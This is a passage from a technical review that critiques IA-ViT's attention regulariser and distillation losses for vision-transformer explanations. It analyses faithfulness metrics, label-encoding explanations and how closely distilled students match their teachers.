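It equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls, and IA-ViT sets it to the median distance between pairs of samples. With functions built from a kernel, the largest difference has an exact formula, so nobody has to search for the best function. For a batch of $n$ pictures, let $\alpha^{\text{I}}_i$ be the explanation head's map for picture $i$ and $\alpha^{\text{E}}_i$ the backbone's. Then

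$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(\alpha^{\text{I}}_i, \alpha^{\text{I}}_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(\alpha^{\text{E}}_i, \alpha^{\text{E}}_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} K(\alpha^{\text{I}}_i, \alpha^{\text{E}}_j)$$

This is the average similarity within one set of maps, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between the sets.

In an example batch of two horse photographs, only one has the source tag. The backbone puts all its attention on the tag in that picture and on the horse's head in the other, while the explanation head puts all its attention on the horse's head in both. Two maps that each concentrate on a different patch have a squared distance of 2, so with $\sigma = 2$ their similarity is $e^{-1} = 0.368$. The average similarity is 1 within the explanation head's maps, 0.684 within the backbone's and 0.684 between the two sets.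 The squared MMD is $1 + 0.684 - 1.368 = 0.316$, so the MMD is 0.562. If the explanation head moves its attention to the tag in the tagged picture, the MMD falls to zero. It would also be zero if the explanation head had the right two maps but swapped them between the pictures, because the formula does not depend on which map belongs to which picture.

Gretton and colleagues prove that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Simpler kernels can miss differences. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one produces extreme values more often.

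### Which maps the regulariser compares

To get the backbone's attention map, Qiang and colleagues take the last of its twelve layers and average the class token's attention to the other tokens over the twelve attention heads. They compare this map with the one from the explanation head's single attention layer. The two maps refer to slightly different vectors, because the class token attends to the patch vectors that enter the last layer, while the explanation head attends to the ones that leave it, after the patches have exchanged information once more.

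IA-ViT's analysis of how the regulariser affects training adapts an argument from *Learning Compact Features via In-Training Representation Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same university department. That paper's method uses MMD to make a network's features similar across two batches of different pictures, which is meant to stop the network adapting too closely to any one batch. MMD ignores which item belongs to which picture, but this does no harm there because the two batches have no matching pairs. The version that Li and colleagues analyse also compares each class separately, whereas IA-ViT's formula mixes all the classes in a batch.

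The analysis concerns how strongly one map pulls on another. With the Gaussian kernel, the pull between two maps at distance $d$ is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\sigma}\, e^{-d^2/\sigma}$$

This is greatest when $d^2 = \sigma/2$. It falls to about a twelfth of its maximum when $d^2 = 4\sigma$, and to less than a thousandth when $d^2 = 9\sigma$. A map that is far from all the others therefore barely affects the regulariser. Qiang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because such maps are probably outliers and ignoring them reduces distraction.

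The regulariser does little to correct large mismatches. This is reasonable for features that should resemble others of the same class, but it could be a drawback for explanations. For example, the backbone might attend to the tag in one unusual picture while the explanation head attends to the horse. Users most need an accurate map in these rare cases, where the classifier uses something unexpected.

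### Accuracy of the two heads

The experiments use four image datasets. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and STL10 has 5,000, both showing animals and vehicles in ten classes. Dog and Cat has 20,000 training images in two classes. The fourth dataset contains 10,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, sorted into two classes by hair colour. Qiang and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data in batches of 64 and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, so the quality of the maps did not affect the choice.

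The last column of the table shows how often the two heads could disagree, calculated from their accuracies. The other figures are from the paper, and all are percentages.

| Dataset | Plain ViT | IA-ViT classifier head | IA-ViT explanation head | Relative drop from plain ViT | Possible disagreement between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.93 | 97.51 | 97.24 | 1.43 | 0.27 to 5.25 |
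| STL10 | 99.31 | 97.73 | 95.42 | 1.59 | 2.31 to 6.85 |
| Dog and Cat | 99.72 | 98.82 | 97.76 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 3.42 |
| CelebA | 96.87 | 96.16 | 96.09 | 0.73 | 0.07 to 7.75 |

The relative drop in accuracy averages 1.16%, which Qiang and colleagues describe as not substantial. But the error rate more than doubled on CIFAR10, from 1.07% to 2.49%. On Dog and Cat it rose from 0.28% to 1.18%, or from 14 to 59 mistakes on the 5,000 test pictures.

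The explanation head is nearly as accurate as the classifier head, but this doesn't establish how often the two give the same answer. On CIFAR10, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.27% of pictures, if they make almost all the same mistakes, to 5.25%, if they never err on the same picture. In the second case, the explanation head would correctly label every picture that the classifier got wrong, and on those pictures its map would accompany a prediction that the classifier never made. The researchers report no agreement figures, although the distillation loss is supposed to produce agreement.

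### Insertion and deletion scores

Qiang and colleagues compare IA-ViT's maps with four post-hoc methods applied to a plain ViT. RawAtt uses the attention weights from the first layer, while Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. AttGrads uses the gradients of the attention weights, and AGCAM combines those gradients with the weights themselves. The comparison uses deletion scores, where lower is better, and insertion scores, where higher is better.

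| Dataset | Score | RawAtt | Rollout | AttGrads | AGCAM | IA-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Deletion | 0.371 | 0.382 | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR10 | Insertion | 0.624 | 0.614 | 0.558 | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| STL10 | Deletion | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.412 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
| STL10 | Insertion | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.612 | 0.644 |
| Dog and Cat | Deletion | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.735 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
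| Dog and Cat | Insertion | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| CelebA | Deletion | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.651 | 0.598 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.872 |

IA-ViT has the best score in seven of the eight rows. On Dog and Cat, AGCAM has the best deletion score and a slightly larger difference between insertion and deletion (0.258 against 0.255). Every method has much higher deletion scores on the two-class datasets, probably because a classifier that has lost all useful information still tends to give one of the two classes a probability of at least 0.5.

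*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformers' reliability, concludes from these results that IA-ViT significantly outperforms post-hoc methods. But the post-hoc maps explain the plain ViT, while IA-ViT's maps explain IA-ViT, which has different weights. Insertion and deletion scores depend on the classifier as well as the map. If IA-ViT's confidence falls faster when any part of the object disappears, it will have lower deletion scores even with equally good maps. Running AGCAM and Rollout on IA-ViT's own classifier head would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the map, but the IA-ViT paper reports no such test.

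The comparison also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Qiang and colleagues used black pixels in one round and blurred pixels in another, and averaged the results. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 explanation methods on a convolutional network and found that the choice of replacement strongly changed their ranking by deletion score, with the same instability in a vision transformer. The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but 80% of that score came from pictures very unlike natural ones. An average over two replacements can hide that different methods rank best under each, and it can't show how the methods would rank under a third.

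The researchers use the difference between the two scores as an extra measure because they expect it to reduce the effect of such unnatural pictures. They don't say whether the confidence in these tests comes from the classifier head or the explanation head. If it comes from the explanation head, good scores show only that the map describes that head.

### What removing each loss does

Qiang and colleagues retrained IA-ViT without the distillation loss, and again without the attention regulariser, on the two-class datasets. The last column is calculated from their results.

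| Dataset | Losses | Classifier head accuracy (%) | Explanation head accuracy (%) | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and Cat | All | 98.82 | 97.76 | 0.6232 | 0.8783 | 0.255 |
| Dog and Cat | No distillation | 99.04 | 49.40 | 0.7085 | 0.8374 | 0.129 |
| Dog and Cat | No regulariser | 99.60 | 99.62 | 0.7264 | 0.8397 | 0.113 |
| CelebA | All | 96.16 | 96.09 | 0.5977 | 0.8719 | 0.274 |
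| CelebA | No distillation | 95.65 | 49.69 | 0.6642 | 0.8134 | 0.149 |
| CelebA | No regulariser | 97.07 | 97.04 | 0.6672 | 0.8216 | 0.154 |

Without distillation, the explanation head predicts no better than chance, because only the regulariser trains it. The regulariser depends only on the head's attention weights, which come from its queries and keys, so the head's value projection and final layers keep their random initial weights.

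Qiang and colleagues conclude that such a head, which can't tell a dog from a cat, can't produce meaningful explanations. Yet on this test its maps score about as well as those of the head trained without the regulariser, which is right 99.62% of the time on Dog and Cat. An explanation head's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the quality of its map.

Output agreement is no better a guide to faithfulness. On Dog and Cat without the regulariser, the two heads are wrong on 0.40% and 0.38% of pictures, so they must agree on at least 99.22%. With all the losses, their accuracies guarantee agreement on only 96.58%, but the maps score much better. This is direct evidence that copying the classifier's answers is not enough to produce a faithful map.

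The regulariser isn't enough by itself either. With only one of the two losses, the difference between insertion and deletion is roughly half as large as with both. On Dog and Cat, both reduced versions do worse than RawAtt and Rollout on the plain ViT, whose differences are 0.173 and 0.154. The losses seem to work together, though it isn't clear from the experiment how. Perhaps distillation makes the backbone keep class information in the patch vectors, while the regulariser makes the class token and the explanation head take it from the same patches.

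The regulariser also accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Without it, the classifier head reaches 99.60% on Dog and Cat, close to the plain ViT's 99.72%, and 97.07% on CelebA, slightly above the plain ViT. Removing the regulariser cut the classifier's error rate on Dog and Cat by two thirds, although Qiang and colleagues say it had no visible effect on classification.

So the regulariser changes the classifier as well as the explanation, and some of the improvement in the scores may come from a classifier that is easier to explain. For instance, the classifier might rely on fewer patches, which would make it easier for any map to rank them correctly. A general loss of confidence can't explain all of the improvement, because it would lower both scores, and the insertion score is higher with the regulariser.

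The paper does not score the class token's last-layer attention as an explanation, although the regulariser pushes the explanation head's map towards it and every vision transformer computes it anyway. If that attention map scored as well as the explanation head's, the extra head would be unnecessary after training. RawAtt is the nearest method in the paper, but it uses the first layer of a different model. Repeating the training several times would also help, because the paper gives one figure for each setting and the small gap between the two reduced versions could be chance.

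The researchers probably measured the classifier head's confidence in these tests, which is the right choice for testing faithfulness. The insertion scores without distillation are above 0.81, whereas an untrained head with two classes to choose from would usually give probabilities near 0.5.

### Gender and hair colour

In the CelebA examples, IA-ViT's maps concentrate on the hair, while the plain ViT's Rollout maps also cover other parts of the face. Qiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the plain model uses features related to gender, so they tested whether the two models treat men and women equally.

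One of Qiang and colleagues' measures is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the share of pictures in the target class that the model labels correctly. They call this demographic parity, although that term usually refers to how often each group receives a positive prediction, whether or not it is correct. The gap was 12.95 points for the plain ViT and 9.81 for IA-ViT. Their other measure, the average of this gap and the gap in false positive rates, fell from 8.69 to 5.76. This implies that the gap in false positive rates alone fell from 4.43 to 1.71 points.

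The researchers take this as evidence that IA-ViT learns "real" features and not spurious ones. A smaller gap is consistent with that, but it reflects the classifier's errors and would be the same whatever the maps showed. Covering the hair and checking whether the prediction changes would test the maps more directly. IA-ViT's accuracy is 96.59% in this comparison but 96.16% in the main results for the same task. If the two figures come from separate training runs, accuracy varies between runs by 0.43 points, which is more than half of the 0.71-point gap between IA-ViT and the more accurate plain ViT on this dataset.

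### Patches that contain other patches

IA-ViT displays each attention weight at its patch's original position in the image, even though the backbone has already mixed information across patches. A high weight on a patch of grass could therefore reflect information about the source tag.

Zhang and colleagues, who discuss IA-ViT as an earlier approach, try to trace this information back in SAP-ViT. They train and freeze the classifier, then train another network to estimate what each final patch vector contains beyond its original patch, and compare that estimate with all the input patches. They describe the result as approximate, with no guarantee of recovering what each patch contributed. One training term also pulls the estimate towards the patch's own input vector, which could bias the map towards that patch.

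A more drastic solution is to prevent the mixing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that processes each part of the object separately, so no part's features can contain information from another. With a backbone the same size as IA-ViT's, it identified bird species with 90.7% accuracy. The paper also compares each part's reported contribution with the effect of removing that part, the kind of test IA-ViT's maps lack. On 200 test pictures, the rank correlation was 0.91 for removing the part's tokens and 0.81 for blanking out its pixels.

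## What matching outputs and attention maps can guarantee

If training brought every loss in IA-ViT to its minimum, the explanation head would copy the classifier head's probabilities exactly and the attention regulariser would be zero. No real training run achieves this, but any remaining fault in the explanation would then come from the losses themselves, and more training or better tuning couldn't remove it.

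### Equal outputs on the training pictures

When the usual distillation loss is at its minimum, the two heads give the same probabilities on every training picture, because the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero only if they are identical. The heads may still differ on any other picture, including a training picture with one patch hidden.

Whether a heat map is faithful depends on how the classifier responds to altered pictures. A heat map that ranks the source tag first is faithful if hiding the tag changes the classifier's prediction. Distillation doesn't test this, because it compares the heads only on pictures where the tag is visible.

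A short calculation shows what is missing. Let $p_c(x)$ and $q_c(x)$ be the probabilities that the classifier head and the explanation head give to class $c$ for picture $x$, and let $x'$ be the same picture with a patch hidden. $D(x)$ is the KL divergence between the two heads on $x$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, $p_c(x)$ and $q_c(x)$ differ by at most $\sqrt{D(x)/2}$. The effects of hiding the patch therefore satisfy

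$$\Big|\,[p_c(x)-p_c(x')] - [q_c(x)-q_c(x')]\,\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{D(x)}{2}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{D(x')}{2}}$$

If $D(x)$ and $D(x')$ are both 0.005, hiding the patch changes the two heads' probabilities by amounts that differ by at most 0.1. But the ordinary distillation loss limits only $D(x)$, not $D(x')$, so hiding the patch can affect the two heads very differently.

Distilling on pictures with hidden patches too would reduce both terms, at least for the kinds of hiding used in training. But this would still only make the two heads' outputs match. The heat map also has to describe the explanation head correctly, and no loss in IA-ViT measures whether it does.

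### Two patches with the same signal

Matching both the outputs and the attention maps still doesn't guarantee that the explanation head is faithful to the classifier. Suppose a picture has two patches, and both always carry the same number $x$, which is 4 in horse photographs and −4 in all others. The source tag and the horse's head would fit this description if every horse photograph contained both and no other photograph contained either. The backbone stores the number in a different coordinate for each patch, so the first patch's vector is $(x, 0)$ and the second's is $(0, x)$.

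Both heads give the first patch an attention weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, but they compute different values from the patch vectors. The classifier head divides the first entry by 0.9 and ignores the second, so its values for the two patches are $x/0.9$ and 0. The explanation head ignores the first entry and multiplies the second by 10, so its values are 0 and $10x$. Their outputs are

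$$\text{classifier head: } 0.9\cdot\frac{x}{0.9} + 0.1\cdot 0 = x \qquad\qquad \text{explanation head: } 0.9\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 10x = x$$

If the output is the logit for "horse" and the logit for "not horse" is always 0, both heads give a horse photograph a probability of 0.982. Their outputs and attention maps match on every picture, so neither distillation nor the attention regulariser provides any further correction. The table shows the probability of "horse" after setting one patch's vector to zero and keeping the attention weights fixed.

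| | Nothing hidden | First patch hidden | Second patch hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| Explanation head | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.500 |

The shared map gives a weight of 0.9 to the patch that the classifier head relies on, but only by chance. If the two heads swapped their value computations, every loss would stay the same, and the map would give that weight to a patch that the classifier ignores.

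The map can fail like this because the regulariser compares only the attention weights, not the patches' contributions (weight times value). Comparing these would reveal the difference, since the contributions are $(x, 0)$ for the classifier head and $(0, x)$ for the explanation head.

The example also depends on the two patches always carrying the same signal. If they carried opposite signals in 1% of the training pictures, the heads would give opposite answers on those pictures, with a KL divergence of 3.86 on each. The average over all pictures would be 0.039, which training could reduce by making the explanation head use the first patch. So distillation rules out more of these mismatches when the training pictures are more varied. It helps least when a shortcut nearly always appears with the real object, which is also when users most need to know which of the two the classifier relies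 on.

### Swapped maps

IA-ViT's regulariser doesn't even guarantee matching maps for each picture, because MMD doesn't depend on which map belongs to which picture. Suppose the backbone's map is $(1,0)$ for one two-patch picture and $(0,1)$ for another, and the explanation head swaps them. With $\sigma = 2$, the average similarity is 0.684 within each set of maps and between the two sets, so the squared MMD is $0.684 + 0.684 - 2 \times 0.684 = 0$. The regulariser therefore does nothing to correct the explanation head's maps, although both are as wrong as they can be. IA-ViT trains on batches of 64 pictures. If all 64 maps differ, there are about $10^{89}$ ways to assign them to the pictures, all with an MMD of zero, and only one is correct.

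Reshuffling the batches helps slightly, because two pictures with swapped maps usually land in different batches, where the swap does affect the MMD. Suppose the explanation head had all the right maps for the dataset but assigned them to pictures at random. The average squared MMD in a batch of $n$ pictures would be $2(1-\kappa)/n$, where $\kappa$ is the average similarity between the maps of different pictures. With $\kappa = 0.37$ and $n = 64$, this is only 0.02.

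Pictures with unusual maps get even less correction, because the pull between two maps weakens when they are far apart. Suppose a typical map spreads its weight evenly over 20 of the 196 patches, and two typical maps share ten patches. The distance between them is then 0.224. IA-ViT sets $\sigma$ to the median distance, which would be about 0.224 here. Now suppose that in one picture the backbone puts all its attention on the source tag, while the explanation head produces a typical map that leaves the tag out. These two maps are 1.02 apart, and their similarity is 0.009.

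The similarity is already so close to zero that a small movement of either map barely changes it, and the pull is about a twentieth of the pull between two typical maps. If $\sigma$ were the median *squared* distance, another common choice, that fraction would be about a hundred-millionth. If all the other maps in the batch match, their effects cancel and only this weak pull remains.

A penalty on each picture separately would fix both problems:

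$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\alpha^{\text{I}}_i - \alpha^{\text{E}}_i\big\|^2$$

It equals 2 for the swapped maps, and the correction it applies grows in proportion to the distance, so the picture with the tag would get about 4.6 times the correction of a typical pair. But it would be zero in the two-patch example, where the maps already match on every picture. It would also make the explanation head copy the backbone's map when that map is a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

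### Whether attention has to find the useful features

The earlier counterexample showed that the bound behind the norm argument by Qiang and colleagues can fail. They argue that attention must line up with the discriminative features for the output to reach its maximum size. If the bound always held, this would be a reason to expect good maps even without copying the backbone's maps.

A very similar argument works in an earlier design by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. Their networks consist of units that multiply an input vector $x$ by a weight vector $w(x)$, which the unit computes from the same input and whose length can't exceed 1:

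$$w(x)^{\top}x = \|w(x)\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta \le \|x\|$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The output, a single number, reaches the limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. The classification loss keeps raising the output for the correct class and lowering the others. Once $w(x)$ has its maximum length, the output can rise further only if $w(x)$ turns towards the input, so training produces alignment.

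IA-ViT's version replaces the two vectors with the attention matrix $A$ and the value matrix $V$:

$$\|S\| = \|A\|\,\|V\|\cos(A,V) \le \|V\|$$

The product of two matrices doesn't follow this formula. $A$ is 196 by 196 and $V$ is 196 by 768, so there isn't an ordinary angle between them. The inequality also requires $\|A\| \le 1$. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) considers the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. It proves that when each row of a matrix contains non-negative weights that sum to one, as in attention, this norm is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the columns also sum to one. When all 196 patches attend only to the same patch, the norm is 14, the factor in the earlier counterexample.

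Choosing a different norm doesn't fix the argument. The Frobenius norm, which that counterexample used to measure the output and the values, is also at least 1 for attention matrices. It equals 1 only when every patch attends equally to all patches, and then the attention picks out no features.

A weaker bound does hold, because each output vector is an average of value vectors and so can't be longer than the longest of them. Viganò and colleagues also prove a bound for the whole matrix, in which each patch's value counts in proportion to the attention the patch receives. But the output reaches this second bound whenever all the patches put their full attention on any single patch, whether it shows the horse's head or empty sky.

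Böhle and colleagues' argument also depends on a loss that keeps increasing the output. IA-ViT has no such loss, and distillation can make the output smaller. Suppose the classifier head's logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the explanation head's are 6, 3 and 0. The explanation head then gives "horse", the first class, a probability of 0.950, while the classifier head gives it 0.867. At a temperature of 1, the gradient on the explanation head's horse logit is +0.08, so training lowers that logit. The explanation head may still learn to attend to useful patches because they help it predict the right class, but the norm argument gives no extra reason to expect this.

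### What a patch's vector contains

The examples so far left out the mixing of information between patches. This mixing can make a map wrong even when the heads' values match too. Suppose an early layer copies the tag's signal into the vector for a patch of grass, whatever the grass looks like, and both heads then put all their attention on that vector. Their outputs, maps and values can all match, and so can the effects of hiding any patch. The map highlights the grass, although hiding the grass changes neither head's answer and hiding the tag changes both.

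Something like this happens in real networks. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) used 100 photographs to study DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They looked for background patches that received more of the class token's final attention than any object patch did. Together, these "rogue" patches received 29% of that attention on average, even though such patches often show only uniform background.

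The researchers traced the effect through the network's layers. Around layers 13 to 15, the rogue patches attended unusually strongly to the class token, which carries information about the whole image. Their vectors began to grow sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on these patches around layer 18. When the researchers blocked all attention from patches to the class token, the average length of the rogue vectors fell by 76%, and their share of the class token's attention fell from 29% to 11.5%. Partly limiting the attention from patches to the class token had intermediate effects. This is good evidence that the rogue patches received information about the whole image through the class token.

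Ma and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified transformer that has only attention and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In this model, the class token's vector keeps the same direction, and every patch gives the token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention. Each layer then shrinks the largest distance between the class token's vector and any patch's vector, relative to the length of the class token's vector, to at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$ of its previous size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 54% of this relative distance remains after twelve layers. Real transformers have other components that can keep the vectors apart, so the figure is only a rough guide.

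This matters for IA-ViT because its regulariser uses the class token's last-layer attention as a reference. If the backbone had rogue patches, the regulariser would pull the explanation head's map towards them. IA-ViT's backbone is smaller than DINOv2-L and was trained differently, so rogue patches may be rarer in it.

Making the map more selective wouldn't solve the problem. SAP-ViT's entropy penalty concentrates its weights on a few patches, which makes its maps easier to read, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't establish which parts of the image supplied the information.

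### Explanations that encode the prediction

A selector is a network that explains a prediction by choosing a few features of the input, such as pixels. A second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those features alone. In several methods the two train together, with a reward for accurate predictions and a limit or penalty on the number of features chosen. If the predictor is accurate, the selector seems to have found the important features.

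Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that this conclusion can be badly wrong. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and encode the class in its choice of pixels. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a simple text example, in which the selector picks out a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate even though the punctuation is not evidence for either class.

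Jethani and colleagues prove that training rewards this behaviour. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. For handwritten digits, ten pixel positions are enough to encode the ten classes.

The researchers detect such codes with an evaluator called EVAL-X, which they train on pictures with randomly chosen pixels hidden. Because the pixels are chosen at random, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which ones are hidden and has to rely on the values of the visible ones. The table compares each method's own predictor with EVAL-X on the same selected pixels from MNIST. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods, BASE-X is a baseline the researchers built, and REAL-X is the method they propose to prevent such codes.

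| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X classified digits from one pixel almost as well as a network did from the whole image (97.8%), but that pixel's value was almost useless for identifying the digit. In detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% with its own predictor to 54% with EVAL-X.

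REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections too, so the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices. The selector then has to find pixels whose values are informative. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. This ranking is closer to a test of plausibility, but the EVAL-X results don't depend on human opinion.

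A selector can also encode information in a subtler way, by showing relevant features but hiding the one that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector could use the blood test to choose the more informative image and then show only that image.

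Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers both forms. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, $y$ the label, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 if the selector chose exactly that set. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

An explanation encodes if knowing which features the selector chose gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. An explanation that always shows the same patch can't encode, because the choice of patch never varies.

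The researchers tested REAL-X on images made of four patches, two showing a colour and two showing a photograph of a cat or a dog. The colour determined which photograph the label depended on. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the photograph that the label depended on and left out the colour. So REAL-X, though meant as a remedy for encoding, can itself encode when its explanations must be very short.

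EVAL-X also ranked the encoding explanation incorrectly, scoring it −0.41 and an explanation that always showed the same photograph −0.61, where higher is better. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of what to show. It scored the encoding explanation −0.87, the fixed one −0.61, and one that showed both the colour and the correct photograph −0.38. Estimating the penalty requires training another classifier, so errors in that classifier can distort the ranking.

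FLINT and IA-ViT have no selector that hides pixels from the classifier, but an attention layer could encode the prediction in a similar way. Suppose the explanation head puts all its attention on the top left corner for horses and the top right corner for cows, and the values of those corners depend only on their positions. The head can then predict correctly even if the corner it highlights shows only sky. If the class token's last-layer attention follows the same pattern, the attention regulariser is also zero. Nobody has shown that IA-ViT does this, but its losses don't rule it out.

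Jethani and colleagues warn of the same danger in networks that output the coefficients of a simple local model, because the coefficients can encode the prediction. SENN is such a network and may have this problem, since shuffling its concept values barely reduced its accuracy on MNIST and QuickDraw.

### How far shared features and simple heads help

The best reply to these examples is that they are possible but unlikely. The two heads share a backbone and have only a few layers each, so the explanation head has little room to produce the same outputs by a different computation.

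This can be proved under strict conditions. Suppose each head is a single linear layer, with weight matrices $W$ and $U$, and both take the same list $z$ of 768 features. If the heads give equal probabilities on every training picture, the entries of $(W-U)z$ are the same for every class on each of those pictures, since softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. If the training pictures' features also vary in all 768 dimensions, this must hold for every possible $z$, so the heads agree on every picture, including those with hidden patches. The two-patch example doesn't meet this last condition, because its patches always carry the same number and so its features vary in only one direction.

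However, two heads that meet these conditions are the same classifier. An explanation head is useful because it has a different form, such as an attention map or a short list of attributes, so the proof doesn't cover it. FLINT's explanation head takes its input from earlier layers than the classifier head does. IA-ViT's takes the patch vectors, while the classifier head takes the class token. Qiang and colleagues say their explanation head ends in a simple linear layer, chosen for interpretability, but in their experiments two fully connected layers follow the attention layer.

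The reply is therefore an empirical claim about what trained networks tend to do. FLINT's two heads share many mistakes on CIFAR10, which gives the claim some support. A more direct test would hide the same patches from both heads and compare how much each prediction changes. IA-ViT's experiments don't include this comparison, and FLINT's test with shuffled attributes covers only the explanation head.

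## Do distilled students match their teachers, and for the same reasons?

The case for explanation heads assumes that a network trained to copy another becomes a close copy. Most experiments on this train a student with its own weights to copy a finished, frozen teacher. Copying is harder here than between two heads on one backbone, but the results are easier to interpret because the teacher can't become more like the student.

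### How close the copies are

Stanton and colleagues mainly studied students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could have copied its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. They trained the students only on the teachers' probabilities, without the true labels.

On handwritten digits, a student trained with enough extra pictures gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of test digits. The teacher, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, was trained on only 200 digits, because with the full dataset every teacher would have been over 99% accurate. This one was right about 85% of the time. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 extra pictures from a larger handwriting collection.

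The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-56 student, a convolutional network with 56 layers, agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test pictures, even with 50,000 computer-generated pictures added to the student's training data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student was slightly more accurate than its ResNet-50 teacher (75.3% against 74.8%) but agreed with it on only 85.5% of pictures.

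The students were large enough for the task. In tests that averaged several teachers, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points.

### Too little data or failed training

One possible explanation is that the student had too few examples of the teacher's behaviour. If this were the main problem, training on more varied pictures should fix it.

Stanton and colleagues tested this with a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks. With ordinary flips and crops of the training pictures and a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher 84.5% of the time. The best alternative, blending pairs of pictures, gave 86%. They also trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and students on the other half or on both halves, and the best agreement was about 85%.

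The other explanation is that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the training pictures. With flips and crops, a ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on those pictures. Agreement fell to 95% with the 50,000 generated pictures, and to 60% with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. Yet students trained with this combination agreed with the teacher on test pictures more often than some students that had matched it better in training, because more varied pictures provide more information about the teacher.

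Longer training helped only a little. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement with the teacher on the training pictures rose from 78.95% after 300 passes over the data to 83.3% after 5,000. The student's starting point mattered much more. Some students started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random weights. Those with 25% or less of the teacher in the mixture ended up as clearly different networks, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference (77.1% agreement on test pictures, against 77.2% for a random start).

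Stanton and colleagues conclude that failed optimisation is a key cause of the mismatch between student and teacher. The ResNet-20 experiment supports this well. But the ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly in training and still differed on test images, so its problem was too little information. Both problems seem real, and solving one tends to make the other worse.

### Agreement compared with a control

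Accurate networks partly agree even without distillation, so Stanton and colleagues also measured how much a teacher agreed with students of another teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) built a study of over 4,000 networks around such controls. Each student started from its teacher's initial weights, as did a control network trained only on the labels. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, distillation barely increased agreement with a ResNet-50 teacher. The distilled students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test pictures and the controls on 15.3%.

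The teacher in that experiment was right on 99.98% of its training pictures and nearly certain of its answers, so its probabilities were almost identical to the labels. When the researchers trained a less certain teacher, using heavily altered pictures, distillation made a real difference, with disagreement at 13.6% for the students and 19.6% for the controls. Most of the extra agreement was on pictures the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 points. This supports treating shared mistakes as the better sign of copying.

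Raising the temperature improved agreement between student and teacher in the experiments by Stanton and colleagues but reduced it in those by Mason-Williams and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that the second team's loss, as printed, lacks the factor of $T^2$, so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

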